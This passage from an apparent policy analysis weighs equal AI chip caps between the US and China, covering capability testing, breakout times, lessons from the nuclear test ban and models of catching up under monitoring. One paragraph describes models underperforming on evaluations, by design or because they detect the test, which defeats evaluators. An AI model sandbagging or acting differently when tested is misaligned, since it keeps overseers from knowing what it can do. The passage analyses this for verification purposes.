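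The software around a model, which lets it use tools and keep track of its work, also affects its score. CAISI notes that its results on one public programming benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in software, prompts and token limits. Suppose a model scored 60% with a tester's standard software and 90% with software its developer designed for it. The standard software would be fairer for comparing two developers, but a government worried about a breakout would want the 90% score, because a violator would use the best software it had.

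Small choices in how a test is run also affect scores. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that tells GLM-5.2 how to format its answers, and found that the model's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without the prompt. The model scored 21% on the test of browser flaws in that report and 24% in the joint report on Kimi K3 two weeks later.

Changes in a test can also look like changes in the lead. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the best American model on Artificial Analysis's index in October and 18 points behind in late November. Tom's Hardware explains that Artificial Analysis had added tests on which Chinese models did worse, and that American companies had also released better models. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate, based on a different index, that the American lead shrank from 15%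 early in 2026 to 3% in October. If a treaty adjusted chip allowances to such numbers, both governments would have a reason to fight over every change to the test.

### What a finished model leaves out

All of these results come from models that the tester could use. A state could keep its best model on a disconnected drive and submit its second-best, and the tester couldn't tell from the score. Scher lists evaluations among the ways to verify research limits, because they can reveal capability gains that a state's declared work doesn't explain. But he notes that they can't work if the development is entirely secret.

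A submitted model may also perform worse than it could, either because its developers intend it to or because it detects the test and behaves differently. Scher says that evaluators lack techniques that stay reliable as models get better at detecting tests, and that they can't yet put an upper limit on what a model can do. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, though a high score is good evidence that it has one. Scher would treat a surprising result as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of a violation.

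Even on an honest test, the score of a state's best model reflects the methods its developers had when they trained it, but breakout time depends on the methods they have now. Suppose a state trains a model, signs the agreement, and then spends two years on lawful research that triples the efficiency of its methods each year. It could now train an equally good model with a ninth of the compute, but the old model's score would not have changed. A state could also have stolen or downloaded a strong model and have little idea how to build the next one.

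A single score mixes different skills, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a mild example. thezvi thinks the model was probably about six months behind overall, but that Moonshot was closer to the frontier in post-training than in pre-training. If so, Moonshot would do better in a breakout that started from an existing model than in one that started from scratch.

Tests are more useful for measuring that head start. If a state's submitted model can already do most of what the agreement forbids, the other side learns that breakout could be quick, whatever the state's multiplier is.

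### Training under observation

A more direct test would have each side train a new model in front of inspectors, using the same small compute budget. This design is hypothetical, and none of the 28 mechanisms in Scher's catalogue works this way. The closest one, a review of training code on monitored chips, checks for forbidden new methods but doesn't measure how good anyone's methods are.

Suppose the budget is 10^22 FLOP, which 100 H100s can deliver in about three days. Each team trains its model from random weights on a cluster with no outside connection, so it can't use an existing model. Inspectors monitor the chips and the training time, and afterwards both sides measure how well the two models predict text that neither team has seen. Models of this size would probably be too weak for tests like CAISI's programming benchmark. The compute on the cluster would be known exactly, which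 removes the formula's biggest weakness.

Each team could train twice, once on a shared dataset and once on its own data. The difference in performance would show roughly how much of its advantage comes from data. A team could still bring in text that a stronger model had written or improved, and so benefit from compute used elsewhere. That would spoil the test as a measure of training methods, but excluding such text altogether would be misleading, because a violator could also use it in a breakout.

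A team can train badly on purpose but can't train better than it knows how, so only a good result would be believable. If the agreement gave more chips to the less efficient state, both would try to look inefficient. If the result affected only the other side's expectations, a state might want to do well, because good methods would also help it respond quickly to a violation, and showing them might discourage cheating.

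A team would also hold back to protect its secrets. Inspectors who saw only the chips and the result would learn that a better method existed, though not what it was. Competitors learned little more than that from OpenAI's announcement of its first reasoning models, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. If inspectors read the code to check that a team was trying its best, they would learn the method itself, and they still couldn't tell whether the team was withholding a better one.

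Even if both sides made a full effort, the test would reveal little about a large run. In the earlier example, a secret method's advantage doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, from 2x at 10^25 FLOP to 8x at 10^27. The same method would give no advantage at 10^24 and would make training four times less efficient at 10^22, so an honest team would leave it out of a test at that scale. The two states would then appear equal, although one could complete a breakout run with an eighth of the compute the other would need.

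Small tests can also misjudge data, since Mohri and colleagues found that some text that harms a small model helps a larger one. A three-day test on 100 chips wouldn't show whether a team could keep 100,000 chips working together for months. Inspectors could learn more by allowing larger runs, but a run large enough to settle the question would give both states practice in what the agreement is meant to prevent.

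The test might work better for post-training. Inspectors could give both teams the same open-weight model and the same budget, and see which team improved it more. Post-training usually needs far less compute than building the original model, so the teams could work on a model much closer in size to the ones that matter. The result would give some indication of how quickly each state could improve a model it already had, but not of which could train a better model from scratch.

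## What does the nuclear test ban show about unequal know-how under equal rules?

No chip cap exists to study, but for thirty years most governments have observed an equal rule on nuclear testing that left some of them with far more stored knowledge than others. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, obliges each party not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). This obligation is the same for a state that has tested a thousand times and one that has never tested.

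### An equal ban after 2,000 explosions

The totals in this table come from the United Nations' *Ending Nuclear Testing*.

| State | Tests by the end of 1996 | Last test | Position on the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,032 | 1992 | Signed, not ratified |
| Soviet Union / Russia | 715 | 1990 | Ratified in 2000, withdrew ratification in 2023 |
| France | 210 | 1996 | Ratified |
| United Kingdom | 45 | 1991 | Ratified |
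| China | 45 | 1996 | Signed, not ratified |
| India | 1 | 1998 | Not signed |

Other counts differ slightly. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 1,030 American tests, plus 24 conducted jointly with Britain. NTI's *Global Nuclear Testing, 1945–2006* also lists 1,030 but leaves out the two bombs dropped on Japan, which may explain the difference.

According to the CTBTO (2026), the organisation in Vienna preparing to enforce the treaty, 188 states have signed it and 179 have ratified it. It is not in force because 44 named states with nuclear technology must all ratify it first, and nine of those ratifications are missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Even so, states have tested on only ten occasions since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 in the five decades before. India and Pakistan account for two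 each, in 1998, and North Korea for the rest.

More than 90% of the CTBTO's planned 337 monitoring facilities are running. Different facilities measure vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and airborne radioactive particles and gases. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a study for the US National Academies, found that the seismic stations could detect unmuffled explosions well below one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) anywhere in the world, because an explosion releases a great deal of energy in a fraction of a second. The treaty's inspections of suspected test sites can't begin until it enters into force.

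### How old tests replace new ones

A state that has stopped testing still needs to know whether its ageing warheads would work. The United States relies on the Department of Energy's Stockpile Stewardship Program for this. Scientists at the department's weapons laboratories use computer codes that simulate a weapon from the firing of its conventional explosives to the end of the nuclear reactions. They can't calculate every step from basic physics, so they check the codes against records of past explosions.

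To assess a warhead from the 1980s, for example, weapons scientists might first simulate related designs that the United States exploded decades ago and compare the results with the measurements from those tests. Where the two disagree, they correct the physics in the code or adjust a poorly known quantity. They then check whether the corrected code also reproduces tests they didn't use to make the correction. If it does, they can simulate the 1980s warhead with whatever corrosion, cracks or replacement parts engineers have found in samples from the stockpile.

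Laboratory experiments help with physics that the old records leave uncertain. In a hydrodynamic test, engineers use conventional explosives to crush a mock weapon core made of a substitute metal, while X-ray machines record its changing shape. Subcritical experiments use real plutonium but can't produce a self-sustaining chain reaction. At the National Ignition Facility in California, 192 laser beams compress a tiny capsule of hydrogen until the hydrogen fuses, which lets scientists check parts of the codes at temperatures and pressures close to those in a weapon. Supercomputers can simulate all these processes together in three dimensions.

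The National Research Council says that confidence in a warhead depends on a high ratio of margin to uncertainty. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a weapon's second stage ignites if the first releases at least 100 units of energy. If the codes predict 130, give or take 10, the margin is 30 and the ratio is 3. If ageing lowers the prediction to 115 and raises the uncertainty to 15, the ratio falls to 1, and the laboratories would have to repair the warhead or study it further.

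A state with few past tests has fewer results to check its codes against, so its predictions are likely to be less certain. If every test were equally informative, the United States, with 23 times as many tests as China, would have a random error nearly five times smaller. The real advantage is probably smaller, because many American tests were of designs that left service long ago.

The 2012 study concluded that the United States could maintain its weapons for the foreseeable future without test explosions if it kept paying for the necessary facilities and staff. The technical means for doing so were better than the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) had anticipated. The old test records therefore probably became more useful during the ban, because better computers and experiments let scientists learn more from them.

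### India's objection and the replies to it

In January 1996, India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, asked the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the test ban treaty, to leave no loophole for refining weapons with or without explosions, according to the United Nations' *Disarmament Conference Hears Further Calls for Rapid Conclusion of Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1996). By June she was complaining that the draft was shaped "more by the technological preferences of the nuclear-weapon States" than by disarmament, according to the United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996). Iran also objected that the draft allowed simulations and subcritical tests.

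Ghose gave her most specific warning on 19 August, saying that subcritical testing, advanced simulation and weapons research with lasers would lead to a fourth generation of nuclear weapons (United Nations, *Many Countries, Despite Concerns, Could Accept Draft Test-Ban Treaty, Disarmament Conference Told*, 1996). India wanted a ban on this work too. In *India and the CTBT negotiations* (2015), she called the treaty discriminatory because it divided states by the scientific knowledge they had at the time.

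India had other reasons to refuse. It wanted the nuclear powers to commit to eliminating their weapons, and it resented a clause that made its own ratification a condition for the treaty to take effect. Ambassador Prakash Shah called this "implied coercion" in the United Nations' *Press Conference by Permanent Representative of India* (1996). India was also protecting its option to test. Ghose thinks Prime Minister Narasimha Rao had probably joined the negotiations to buy time for a test, and India tested in 1998. This self-interest suggests that a less discriminatory text might not have won India's signature, but it doesn't make the argument about unequal knowledge wrong.

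John Holum, the head of the US arms control agency, replied that the ban would hold back American weapons designers too. A report by the Acronym Institute quotes his list of weapons that no nuclear state could confidently pursue without tests, including X-ray lasers powered by nuclear explosions and very low-yield "mini-nukes". Pakistan agreed with India that the ban was too narrow but was willing to endorse it because it would help constrain new types of weapon. The UN General Assembly approved the text by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

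The 2012 study supports part of each side's case. It found that the nuclear powers could probably modify their weapons without explosions if the changes stayed within the range of designs they had tested. It also found that Russia and China probably could not deploy new types of strategic weapon outside that range without several tests of more than a kiloton each, which other states would probably detect. India was right that simulation would let experienced states keep improving their weapons, but it seems to have overestimated by how much.

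The study found that even a state with no test experience could confidently build a simple fission bomb if it had enough uranium or plutonium. Test records matter most for advanced designs, so a ban on explosions doesn't prevent a state that can get the material from building the crudest weapons.

### Why China signed with 45 tests

Johnson (2009), in *Unfinished Business*, says that the test ban treaty would probably freeze the differences in capability among the five established nuclear powers, which suited the United States. China's chief negotiator, Sha (2014), similarly wrote in *US can untie the nuclear knot* that Washington's real aim was to keep its arsenal overwhelmingly superior in quantity and quality. Yet China was the second state to sign, after the United States.

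International pressure was one reason. Sha says the United States put great pressure on China during the talks. But China also completed more tests before it stopped, with explosions in 1995, during the negotiations, and a final one in July 1996. The Independent reported that the last was only about five kilotons and might have served to calibrate instruments for later computer simulations. If so, China was using its last lawful explosions to collect data that would make further tests less necessary.

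China may also have received technical help. Ghose says it is "understood" that the United States agreed to share data from non-explosive tests with China to win its support for the text. *Chinese nuclear threat is real*, a 1999 opinion piece in The Japan Times, cites a press report that the US defence secretary offered China simulation technology in 1994 in exchange for signing. Both accounts are second-hand, so they are weak evidence that any transfer took place, but they suggest that people close to the negotiations thought unequal know-how could be bargained over.

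Beijing also won a change to the inspection rules. The United States wanted a simple majority of the treaty's 51-member Executive Council to be enough to authorise an inspection, while China preferred two-thirds, or 34 votes. They settled on 30. Johnson describes this as the only substantive change to the late June draft. The compromise made it harder for the United States and its allies to inspect Chinese sites, but it did not reduce the American lead in test data.

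Perhaps most importantly, China didn't need to match American designs. A state that wants nuclear weapons mainly to deter an attack can rely on larger, less refined warheads, provided enough of them would survive and reach their targets. The treaty also didn't limit missiles and other delivery systems, and Arnett and Ferm noted at the time that modernising these had become more important than modernising warheads.

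China has still not ratified. Sha blames American behaviour and says he firmly believes that China would follow if the United States ratified.

### Suspicions about very small tests

The United States, which has the most test experience, now says that the ban puts it at a disadvantage. In October 2025 Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it was unclear whether Trump meant explosions or missile launches.

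*US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said the United States would match low-yield tests that it accuses China and Russia of conducting in secret. He cited a magnitude 2.75 event recorded in Kazakhstan on 22 June 2020. He said it was an explosion that China had probably muffled by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

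The evidence for that test is disputed. China called the accusation "outright lies", and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no conclusive evidence of an explosion and no unusual activity in satellite images of China's test site. The CTBTO said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but that its network can't detect explosions below about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. The network therefore can't settle whether Yeaw, who called the treaty a "fig leaf", is right.

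In March, Undersecretary of State Thomas DiNanno told senators that the administration had not decided what a testing programme would look like, according to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026). He didn't rule out underground explosions, and said that testing by others put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". The United States is also trying to improve detection. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an experiment with conventional explosives meant to help the country recognise muffled tests.

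Even if the accusations are true, small tests would have limited value. The National Research Council found that experienced states could use them to partly check their codes and to modernise their arsenals, but that new types of strategic weapon would need larger explosions. Resuming full tests could reduce the American lead, because a government that already has the best records has less to learn from another explosion than its rivals do. Experts interviewed for Losey's *Experts* (2025) expected other countries to test in response and catch up on nuclear knowledge.

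### Where chips resemble bombs, and where they don't

A chip cap and the test ban both leave stored know-how untouched. The American test records and weapon codes correspond to an AI leader's proven training methods and finished models. But the test ban favors the leader more in one respect, because it allows states to buy ever faster computers, which make old test data more useful, whereas a chip cap restricts computers.

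A limit on the size of training runs, such as the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty, is a closer parallel to a test ban than a chip cap is. Such a limit would leave new methods unproven at full scale. A developer that had completed many large runs before signing could check predictions from small runs against its records of the large ones, just as weapons scientists check simulations against data from old explosions. Those records would be most useful for methods similar to the ones it had already used.

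But not knowing whether a design works restrains weapons designers more than it would restrain AI developers. To find out whether a radically new warhead works, a government has to set off an explosion that others would probably detect, and it can't rely on a deterrent that might fail. An AI developer can test a finished model privately on the chips that trained it and, if the result is poor, change the method and try again. An unproven training method may therefore delay a violator by months, but the violator can still end up with a system it trusts.

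Explosions are also much easier to detect than methods. Seismic waves travel through the ground whether or not the tester cooperates, but a researcher who discovers a better way to train a model produces no such signal. According to the 2012 study, how much a state gains from low-yield tests depends on its test experience and the sophistication of its designs. Small AI experiments may likewise teach an experienced team more than an inexperienced one, so work below the inspectors' threshold could widen the gap between them.

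The test ban also gives other states more time to respond to a violation than a chip cap does. A violator would need several explosions to develop a new type of weapon, and then time to manufacture it. The United States has aimed to be able to resume testing within 24 to 36 months, and the National Research Council thought regulations might delay it more than technical work would. In the earlier breakout example, by comparison, the leader finished its training run in 96 days.

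Know-how probably spreads much faster in AI than in nuclear weapons. Governments have kept the details of advanced warheads secret for decades, and the test ban stopped China from learning more through nuclear tests, the most direct way to learn. DeepSeek took only four months to follow OpenAI's first reasoning models, and a cap on chips alone would let a follower keep training models. A lead in AI methods may therefore be shorter than the nuclear case suggests, unless governments begin to guard training methods as closely as warhead designs.

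Unlike a warhead in storage, a trained AI model can help build its successor, whereas people have to interpret old nuclear test records. So the differences between nuclear arsenals could stay roughly the same for decades, but a gap between two AI models might widen.

France resumed nuclear testing in September 1995 and conducted six tests before stopping in early 1996, while China continued testing until two months before it signed the test ban. States that expected a limit on AI training runs would have a similar reason to complete their largest runs first, and could then keep the resulting models and experience.

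China could accept an unequal freeze because less advanced warheads were still enough to deter an attack. There is no agreed level at which an AI system is good enough to protect a state from a rival with a better one. If a more capable system could disable a weaker state's defences or quickly help build an even better system, the weaker state would have much more reason than China had in 1996 to refuse an agreement that left it behind.

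## Would equal chip caps lock in the leader's advantage or wear it away?

If a state trails in both chips and methods, an equal cap closes only the gap in chips. Suppose the leader has five times as many chips as the follower and methods that are twice as efficient. The leader's effective compute is ten times the follower's before the cap and twice the follower's afterwards. If the follower's methods are twice as efficient instead, the leader has 2.5 times the follower's effective compute before the cap, but the follower has twice the leader's as soon as the cap takes effect.

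### How large is the American chip lead?

The United States probably has five to ten times as much AI computing capacity as China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, which is a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. Epoch AI's earlier count of large chip clusters in May 2025 implied 5 to 1, while *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) puts the ratio at about 10 to 1.

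Nobody knows precisely how much AI compute China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that the chips China bought, smuggled, made or could use remotely total about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A second estimate, based on what Chinese models need, was nearly the same, but ChinaTalk is confident in the figure only to within an order of magnitude. For smuggled chips alone, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

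Rented chips add to the uncertainty about the ratio. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an Institute for Progress (IFP) estimate that China gets nearly a quarter of its supply through remote access. If Epoch's 10% excludes those chips, including them would raise China's share to about 13% and lower the ratio to between 5 and 6 to 1. A treaty would have to specify whose cap a rented chip counts towards.

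The next table uses a ratio of 7 to 1. Its first row assumes that methods explain the whole seven-month American lead in test scores and that they improve sixfold a year.

| American methods compared with Chinese | Effective compute now | Under an equal cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times as efficient | US ahead 20 to 1 | US ahead 2.8 to 1 |
| 1.3 times as efficient | US ahead 9 to 1 | US ahead 1.3 to 1 |
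| Equally efficient | US ahead 7 to 1 | Level |
| Half as efficient | US ahead 3.5 to 1 | China ahead 2 to 1 |

A rough calculation suggests that the truth is nearer the middle rows than the first. At 6.5 points on Epoch's index for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, a sevenfold chip advantage adds 12.6 points, or 11 months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of about 14 points a year. Distillation saves Chinese labs three to six months, according to the estimate from inside DeepSeek, so without it their lag would be 10 to 13 months instead of seven. Chips would then account for nearly all of the lag, and American methods would be between one month behind Chinese methods and two months ahead.

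The answer depends a good deal on the exchange rate. At 8 points instead of 6.5, Chinese methods could be three months ahead, and at 5 points American methods could be nearly five months ahead, a multiplier of about 2. National chip totals are also a poor measure of training compute, because companies use many of their chips to serve customers.

IFP's own analysis, as summarized by Heffernan (2026) in *United States vs China*, reaches a similar conclusion. A 16-fold American advantage in training compute would imply a lead of about 13 months, and distillation removes roughly half of that lead. The remaining 6.5 months match the observed lead, so methods would explain little of it. This supports the calculation only weakly, because the summary is second-hand and distillation is hard to measure.

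### The case for lock-in

Most arguments about lasting leads concern open competition or export controls, not an equal cap, so they need some adapting. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* disputes the idea of a durable lead, which it finds in Google's advice to the government and in Trump's Executive Order 14179, which pledges to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. According to Chip.pl's *Szanse Chin na wyprzedzenie USA w wyścigu o AI są małe* (2026), Tang Jie, who co-founded the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai), worries that the gap may still be widening, because American companies do not disclose many of their advanced models.

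Under an equal cap, methods, talent and data would account for the whole difference in effective compute, but this would not make the difference larger. The more serious worry for the follower is that it could no longer compensate with more chips. A state whose methods are half as efficient can draw level by acquiring twice as many chips if there is no cap, but under a cap it has to improve its methods or stay behind.

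China would give up little over the next few years by closing off that route. Epoch expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. But a cap that lasted into the late 2030s might hold China back just as its chip industry caught up.

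American companies could use their larger budgets to widen their lead in talent and data, which a chip cap doesn't limit. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that Chinese companies are short of funds as well as chips, with OpenAI worth nearly $800 billion and leading listed Chinese AI companies worth about $20 billion. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five largest American cloud companies would spend $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against about $102 billion for China's major companies. If a cap stopped American companies from buying chips, redirecting 1% of that budget would provide $7.6 billion a year for researchers and expert data. However, investors provide much of this money because they expect more chips to bring in more revenue, so a cap might also shrink the budget.

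Secrecy would probably slow the spread of methods. In the main example of Gan's model, halving the rate of spread lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. A follower with equal chips would depend less on that spread.

### Do research leads compound?

The remaining argument for lock-in is that a lead in research helps produce a bigger one. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), models two economies with gaps in technology, deployment and hardware. In some simulations, imitation wears down an early lead, while in others feedback turns even a modest lead into lasting dominance. Sytsma drew many inputs from deliberately wide ranges, so the study shows that both outcomes are possible but not how likely either is.

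If nothing else affected the technology gap between the two states, a single number, λ, would determine how it changes. The gap, x, is the natural logarithm of the ratio between their technology levels, and it would change at a rate of λ × x per year. If λ is negative, the gap closes, and if λ is positive, it grows faster the wider it gets. The next table applies values from Sytsma's study to a leader whose technology starts out twice as good.

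| λ | Where the value comes from | Ratio after five years |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | Fastest catch-up considered | 1.2 |
| −0.15 | Usual rate at which research knowledge goes out of date | 1.4 |
| +0.1 | The study's "intelligence explosion" example | 3.1 |
| +0.5 | Highest value considered | About 4,600 |

The top value rests on Sytsma's assumptions that automated research makes the leader's software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress improves the quality of its technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up survives imitation. Such a leader would pull ahead by about 0.5 a year on the logarithmic scale. Using this rate for λ makes the leader pull ahead faster as the gap widens. The calculation does not justify that, so the last row is closer to a stress test than a forecast.

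An equal chip cap would interrupt some of the feedback in Sytsma's model by preventing a richer economy from investing its gains in more hardware. The cap would also weaken the loop between users and data described earlier, but it would not stop AI systems from improving AI systems unless the agreement also restricted research. Even if that improvement continued, the gap created by a difference in research skill would eventually stop growing if new ideas get harder to find as methods improve, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues.

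So compounding gives reason to expect lock-in mainly if one state automates its research well before the other and keeps the results secret. Sytsma's simulations also suggest that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small, and that intervention rarely helps once self-improving AI is widening the gap. A follower that noticed such a lead late might be able to do little about it within the agreement.

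### The case for erosion

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that the United States had $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024 to China's $9.3 billion, and has ten times the computing capacity, yet these advantages have not produced a durable gap in capability. That is good evidence against runaway leads but weaker evidence that leads disappear, because Chinese models were about seven months behind on average from 2023 to 2025 and were probably still that far behind in autumn 2026. Since China kept pace with far fewer chips, an equal cap should help it close the gap, unless it kept pace mainly through distillation and the cap came with stricter secrecy.

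Another argument is that scarcity has made Chinese developers more efficient. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese companies responded to export controls with compute-efficient models and better software for weaker chips. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls Chinese researchers "incredibly inventive" with far less computing power. If a cap forced everyone to economise, their experience would be valuable immediately.

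But an equal cap would make chips scarce for both states, whereas export controls make them scarce only for China. American developers would have the same reason to economise, and could study the techniques that DeepSeek and others have published. China's advantage in frugality would probably be largest at the start and then shrink. Frugality also has limits. Chip.pl notes that Chinese engineers get the most out of a few chips, while some observers think they still lag in the risky work that opens up new directions.

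Lin Junyang, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave China less than a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. Chip.pl links his pessimism to the gap in computing power, which lets American companies put enormous resources into research on future models while Chinese companies use up their chips on current operations. An equal cap would remove much of that gap, so his forecast is weak evidence that such a cap would lock in the American lead.

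An equal cap might also help China keep its researchers. In the Hindustan Times article, a Shanghai investor said that engineers without access to chips might change jobs or leave the country. Under an equal cap, moving to the United States would no longer give a researcher access to far more chips, though higher pay might still be a reason to go.

It is less clear how much equal chips would speed up the follower's research. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* argues that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because those states probably already have enough hardware for the experiments. If so, a lack of chips has barely slowed China's progress on methods, and more chips would add little. An equal cap would still remove the American advantage in final training runs, but the gap in methods would continue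 to depend on people and secrecy.

A tight cap would also reduce any American advantage from methods that work best in very large runs. On balance, the evidence suggests that the overall lead would shrink at first, because the chip ratio is so large. The smaller lead in methods might then shrink or grow, and automated research is the most plausible way for it to grow.

### Gan's model of catching up

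If erosion wins, the follower catches up sooner, including when it cheats. Gan's November 2026 preprint, an economic model of an agreement to pause frontier AI, shows what that could do to the agreement. The follower secretly resumes research while the leader stays paused. Let G be the gap in capability when this starts and a the follower's own progress per month. As before, δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The gap then shrinks at a rate of a + δG. Solving for the moment when it reaches zero gives a catch-up time of

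T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG / a

Here u is the ratio of the follower's initial gain from diffusion to its gain from its own research. Suppose δ is 13% a month and u is 3.9, so that diffusion provides about 80% of the follower's initial progress. Catching up then takes 12 months, twice the six-month lag, because diffusion fades as the gap closes.

A follower that does more of its own research does not slow down in this way. In Gan's full model, research also speeds up as models improve and chips accumulate. The next table gives the model's results for a follower that, in every case, is six months behind when the pause begins. The last column compares the monitoring needed to deter cheating with the baseline.

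| Follower's research capacity compared with leader's | Initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time | Monitoring needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (baseline) | 81% | 12.0 months | 1x |
| 0.27 | 61% | 9.1 months | 1.3x |
| 0.42 | 41% | 7.6 months | 1.6x |
| 0.71 | 0% | 6.0 months | 2.0x |
| 1.00 (equal compute) | 0% | 4.4 months | 2.7x |

In the model, monitoring produces findings at random, at an average of m per month. If the other side has w months in which a finding would still be useful, it catches the violator in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). If w falls from 12 months to 4.4, m has to rise by a factor of 2.7 to keep that probability the same.

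Gan calls quite a low level of monitoring sufficient. In the example, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches 32%, so a state that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. A government that insisted on a 90% chance of timely detection would need a finding every 5.2 months on average in the baseline, and every 1.9 months with equal compute.

Monitoring also costs money, and each state will pay only up to what it gains from cooperating. With Gan's chosen payoffs, an agreement can therefore work only if the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up. The baseline meets that condition, but the equal-compute case fails it from the first day. If monitoring cost half as much, 3.45 months would be enough, and the equal-compute agreement could begin.

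### What the equal-compute case leaves out

The 4.4-month figure assumes that the leader's and follower's researchers are equally productive, so it leaves out the talent gap, one of the hidden advantages in dispute. Gan's equation for followers without diffusion can be used to include it. If the follower's researchers were half as productive as the leader's, catching up would take 8.0 months instead of 4.4, and deterrence would need about 1.5 times the baseline monitoring. If the follower's researchers were 50% more productive, catching up would take 3.1 months.

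The same case assumes no diffusion. Under the simpler formula, adding diffusion at the baseline rate would reduce the 4.4 months to roughly 3.6. Lax security would therefore shorten the response time further, but by much less than it helps a follower with few chips.

Gan's agreement also differs from a chip cap in that it pauses capability research while each state's computing capacity keeps doubling every six months. A chip cap fixes the hardware and leaves research free unless another clause restricts it. Gan's agreement weakens over time because the hardware keeps growing. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years, and cooperation becomes unsustainable after 18.9 months. Doubling every six months may be too fast an assumption, since Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has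 doubled about every nine months since 2024.

With chips fixed, this decline would stop only if research also stopped, since better methods shorten breakout times too.

The payoffs and monitoring costs, like the lag and the catch-up time, are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. The direction of the result is more credible than the numbers because it follows from the simple premise that a follower that can do more for itself needs less time to catch up.

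### Fairer terms, less time

An equal cap looks fairer to the follower than a cap that preserves the leader's advantage, but it may give the leader less time to respond to cheating, depending on how the two states reach equality. In the earlier breakout example, the follower needed 289 days with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the leader, with a multiplier of 3, needed 96. The next table starts from a sevenfold chip lead instead.

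| Leader's and follower's chips | Leader's breakout time | Follower's breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 700,000 and 100,000 | 14 days | 289 days |
| Both 700,000 | 14 days | 41 days |
| Both 100,000 | 96 days | 289 days |

If the follower builds up to the leader's level, its breakout time falls from 289 days to 41, far less than the 120 days the other side needs to detect a breakout and respond. If the leader comes down to the follower's level, the leader's breakout time rises from 14 days to 96 and the follower's does not change. Gan's equal-compute case is an example of the first scenario, because it gives the follower the leader's research capacity.

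If research capacity grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a follower with equally good researchers, no diffusion and chips fixed at a seventh of the leader's original number would need about 13 months to catch up. A cap at that level would therefore leave more time than the baseline, but the leader would have fewer chips with which to respond after coming down to it.

The cap of 100,000 chips in these examples is about a 28th of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's stock, so both countries would have to give up nearly all their AI chips. A cap near China's present stock would require the United States to give up about six-sevenths of its chips, and breakout times would be much shorter than those in the table.

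Fairness also affects how much a state wants to cheat. In Gan's model, a follower that expects less control after an open race also gains less from cooperating, so it is more tempted to break out. The agreement holds only if the follower would need at least 11.2 months to catch up when it expects 40% of control, or 6.9 months when it expects 50%. If equal chips raised its expected share from 40% to 50%, the time needed would fall by about four months, but the time available would fall by almost eight, from 12.0 to 4.4. In this example, the harm from faster catch-up would outweigh the benefit of greater fairness.

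When the states are equal in capability as well as chips, any secret progress puts the violator ahead. If any lead were decisive, no monitoring would deter cheating. If a violator needed a 12-month lead to gain anything important, each side would again have 12 months to respond at the start. How much time equal states need therefore depends on how much a short lead matters, which nobody knows.

In Gan's baseline, a follower that overtakes a paused leader still reaches the final level of AI second, because its research is only about an eighth as fast as the leader's. This gives the leader some protection even if it responds too late. With equal chips and equally good researchers, the leader would lose that protection.

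### How Washington and Beijing see it

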